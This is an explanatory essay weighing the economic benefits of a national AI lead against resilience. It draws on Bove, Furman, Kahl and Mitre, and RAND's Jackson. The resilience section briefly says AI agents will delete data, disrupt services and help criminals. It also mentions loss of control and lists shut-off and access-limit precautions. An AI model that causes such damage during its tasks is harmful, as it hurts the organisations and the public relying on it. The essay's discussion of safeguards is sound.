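Small effects now don't rule out large ones later. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, compares the present with the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow joked that computers appeared everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A productivity boom followed from 1995 to 2004. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that in 1998 Paul Krugman predicted the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

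Even a modest improvement in productivity growth would be valuable. EIG, an American economic policy group, calculates that if growth rose from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, GDP per person would be 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. RAND points out that GDP largely misses the value of free services such as chatbots, so good tutoring from a free chatbot would add almost nothing to the statistics.

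Bove also reports that employees who use AI are working faster but that the economy as a whole hasn't become more efficient. One possible reason is that AI speeds up only part of a job. A software company that writes code faster, for example, still has to decide what to build, review the code and find customers. If coding is 40% of the work on a product and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole job takes about 73% as long as before. Making coding ten times as fast would only reduce that to 64%. A better model helps most if it can also do the other 60% of the work.

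### When the best model matters

For some tasks, a few months' advantage in model quality matters a lot. A company searching its software for flaws needs a model at least as good as the attackers', and a mathematician may need the only model that can solve a problem. The best models may also need less skill to use. If firms are holding back because AI makes too many mistakes, a better model could speed up adoption by itself. This is a reasonable answer to Ding.

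For routine office work, an older model may be good enough, and price matters more. Carollo and colleagues cite polling from March 2026 in which fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI chose open-source models, so most evidently don't yet choose the cheapest option. But open-source models have recently gained a lot of ground on services that let developers switch between models. Customers of these services tend to be heavy users and probably watch costs more closely.

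Slow institutions can cancel out a lead in AI. The Cipher Brief reports that the American military can take over a year to certify a supplier and its model. If China fields its own models at once, an American model released six months ahead of China's will be at least six months behind China's newest by the time soldiers can use it. Shortening the process by six months would help the military as much as six more months of lead, without holding anyone back.

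Factories need robots, engineers and managers willing to redesign production. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre consider the United States strong in software but behind China in manufacturing. They propose tax credits and grants for industrial AI, and retraining for workers who lose their jobs, none of which depends on having the world's best model.

### RAND's case for resilience

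How much a country benefits from AI also depends on the harm AI causes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) borrows Ding's distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon to benefit from it. He adds that during the marathon, AI systems will delete data, disrupt services and help criminals. The winner will be the country with the largest benefits after subtracting that harm, which may not be the country that won the sprint.

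Jackson expects such failures even with good precautions. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. AI agents act quickly and often work inside systems that were already complicated. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed companies that already use AI, and only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

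His example is a runner-up that gets advanced AI later but whose AI failures cost it 5% less. The numbers below are invented to show how much this could matter. The leader's AI brings gross benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up gets the same AI six months later.

| Leader's yearly cost of failures | Leader's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up's total is larger |
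|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After about 90 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After about 10 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 19 months |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |

Resilience decides the competition only if failures cost nearly as much as AI brings in, or if one country is far better at preventing and repairing them. Jackson says the incidents so far have cost fairly little and have mostly hurt the people or organisations that caused them, which is closest to the top row. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 were a warning that this could change, but they too did little economic damage. His argument is therefore a better case for resilience as insurance than a prediction that the most resilient country will win.

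The insurance would mostly be ordinary precautions. People could keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't reach. A company could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, restrict what it can access and keep a way to shut it off. Power and telephone companies could stay able to run their networks by hand. Data centre operators could develop ways to stop one customer's misbehaving AI without switching off everyone else's.

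Local emergency services would need plans for AI incidents and clear legal authority to cut off a system that was causing harm. National governments could set rules on liability and insurance, investigate serious failures, help workers who lose their jobs to AI, and prepare for disease outbreaks. Some of this would be useful even if AI never caused a disaster. But maintaining manual controls and spare systems costs money, and companies may hesitate to pay if a less careful company could still bring down the network they share.

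In June 2026, customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a US government order. A hospital or business that depended on one of them would have had the same problem as if the model had failed, so alternatives matter. A lead in AI does not protect against this, and it may increase the danger if it encourages people to rely on a single American supplier.

Jackson deliberately leaves out human extinction and other extreme outcomes. Resilience doesn't help after a catastrophe that nobody can recover from, so it can't replace preventing loss of control.

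### What leadership brings in return

Supporters of a national lead in AI can cite large financial gains. Furman finds that seven companies closely tied to the AI boom account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies building AI models have grown extremely fast and now make up a noticeable part of the software industry. This income pays for research, wages and taxes. But much of the gain in share prices goes to existing shareholders, and Furman warns that losing those gains could undo much of the growth they have brought.

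Exports and technical standards could make an American advantage last longer. If foreign hospitals and governments build their services around American chips and models, they may keep buying them even after a rival catches up. Kahl and Mitre report that David Sacks has said having 80% of the world on American technology would count as winning. But they warn that American companies concentrate on wealthy countries, while China offers poorer ones subsidised infrastructure and AI that is good enough. In those markets, a cheaper service or a loan would probably win more customers than a slightly better model.

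A lead could also bring medical and scientific advances sooner. If an AI system discovered a treatment that saved 10,000 lives a year, getting it six months earlier would save about 5,000 people, some of them in other countries. But new drugs usually spend years in clinical trials, and a faster trial system could save more time than a six-month lead in AI. Patients could also benefit from a discovery made outside the United States, as long as someone makes the treatment, tests it and sells it at a price they can afford.

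### Where the two aims help each other, and where they compete

Some measures would serve AI supremacy and the public equally well. New power stations can supply both data centres and homes. Better security protects a company's customers as well as its lead. Training more engineers helps laboratories and the firms that use their models. Reliable safety tests could make hospitals and businesses more willing to adopt AI.

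AI is already competing with other investment for money. Furman estimates that the United States spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction fell by 22% in the past year. AI is probably not the only cause, but extra demand from the boom pushes up interest rates, which makes factories and houses more expensive to build. Carollo and colleagues find that the boom has also raised the prices of memory chips and some other goods enough to increase overall inflation.

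Most of this money is private, so the government could not simply spend it on schools or emergency services instead. But policies pursuing AI supremacy have encouraged the spending by offering federal land and faster permits. Collyns (2026) reports in *Data Centers* that the building surge is boosting the economy but also provoking heated opposition. Resilience would cost little by comparison. One percent of a year's spending on data centres and their equipment would be $8.4 billion.

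The two aims also compete for officials' attention. Jackson finds that both the American Action Plan and China's plans include measures to manage AI's risks, but that neither country treats the ability to manage those risks as a major source of national advantage. A government that judges success by its lead in AI has little reason to track how many small firms use AI well or how quickly a city could restore electricity after an outage.

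Export controls create a more direct conflict, because chips withheld from China to keep them out of military laboratories might otherwise have gone to hospitals. The controls also limit how much cheap AI Chinese companies can offer to poorer countries. Security may justify these losses, but they fall mostly on people outside the United States.
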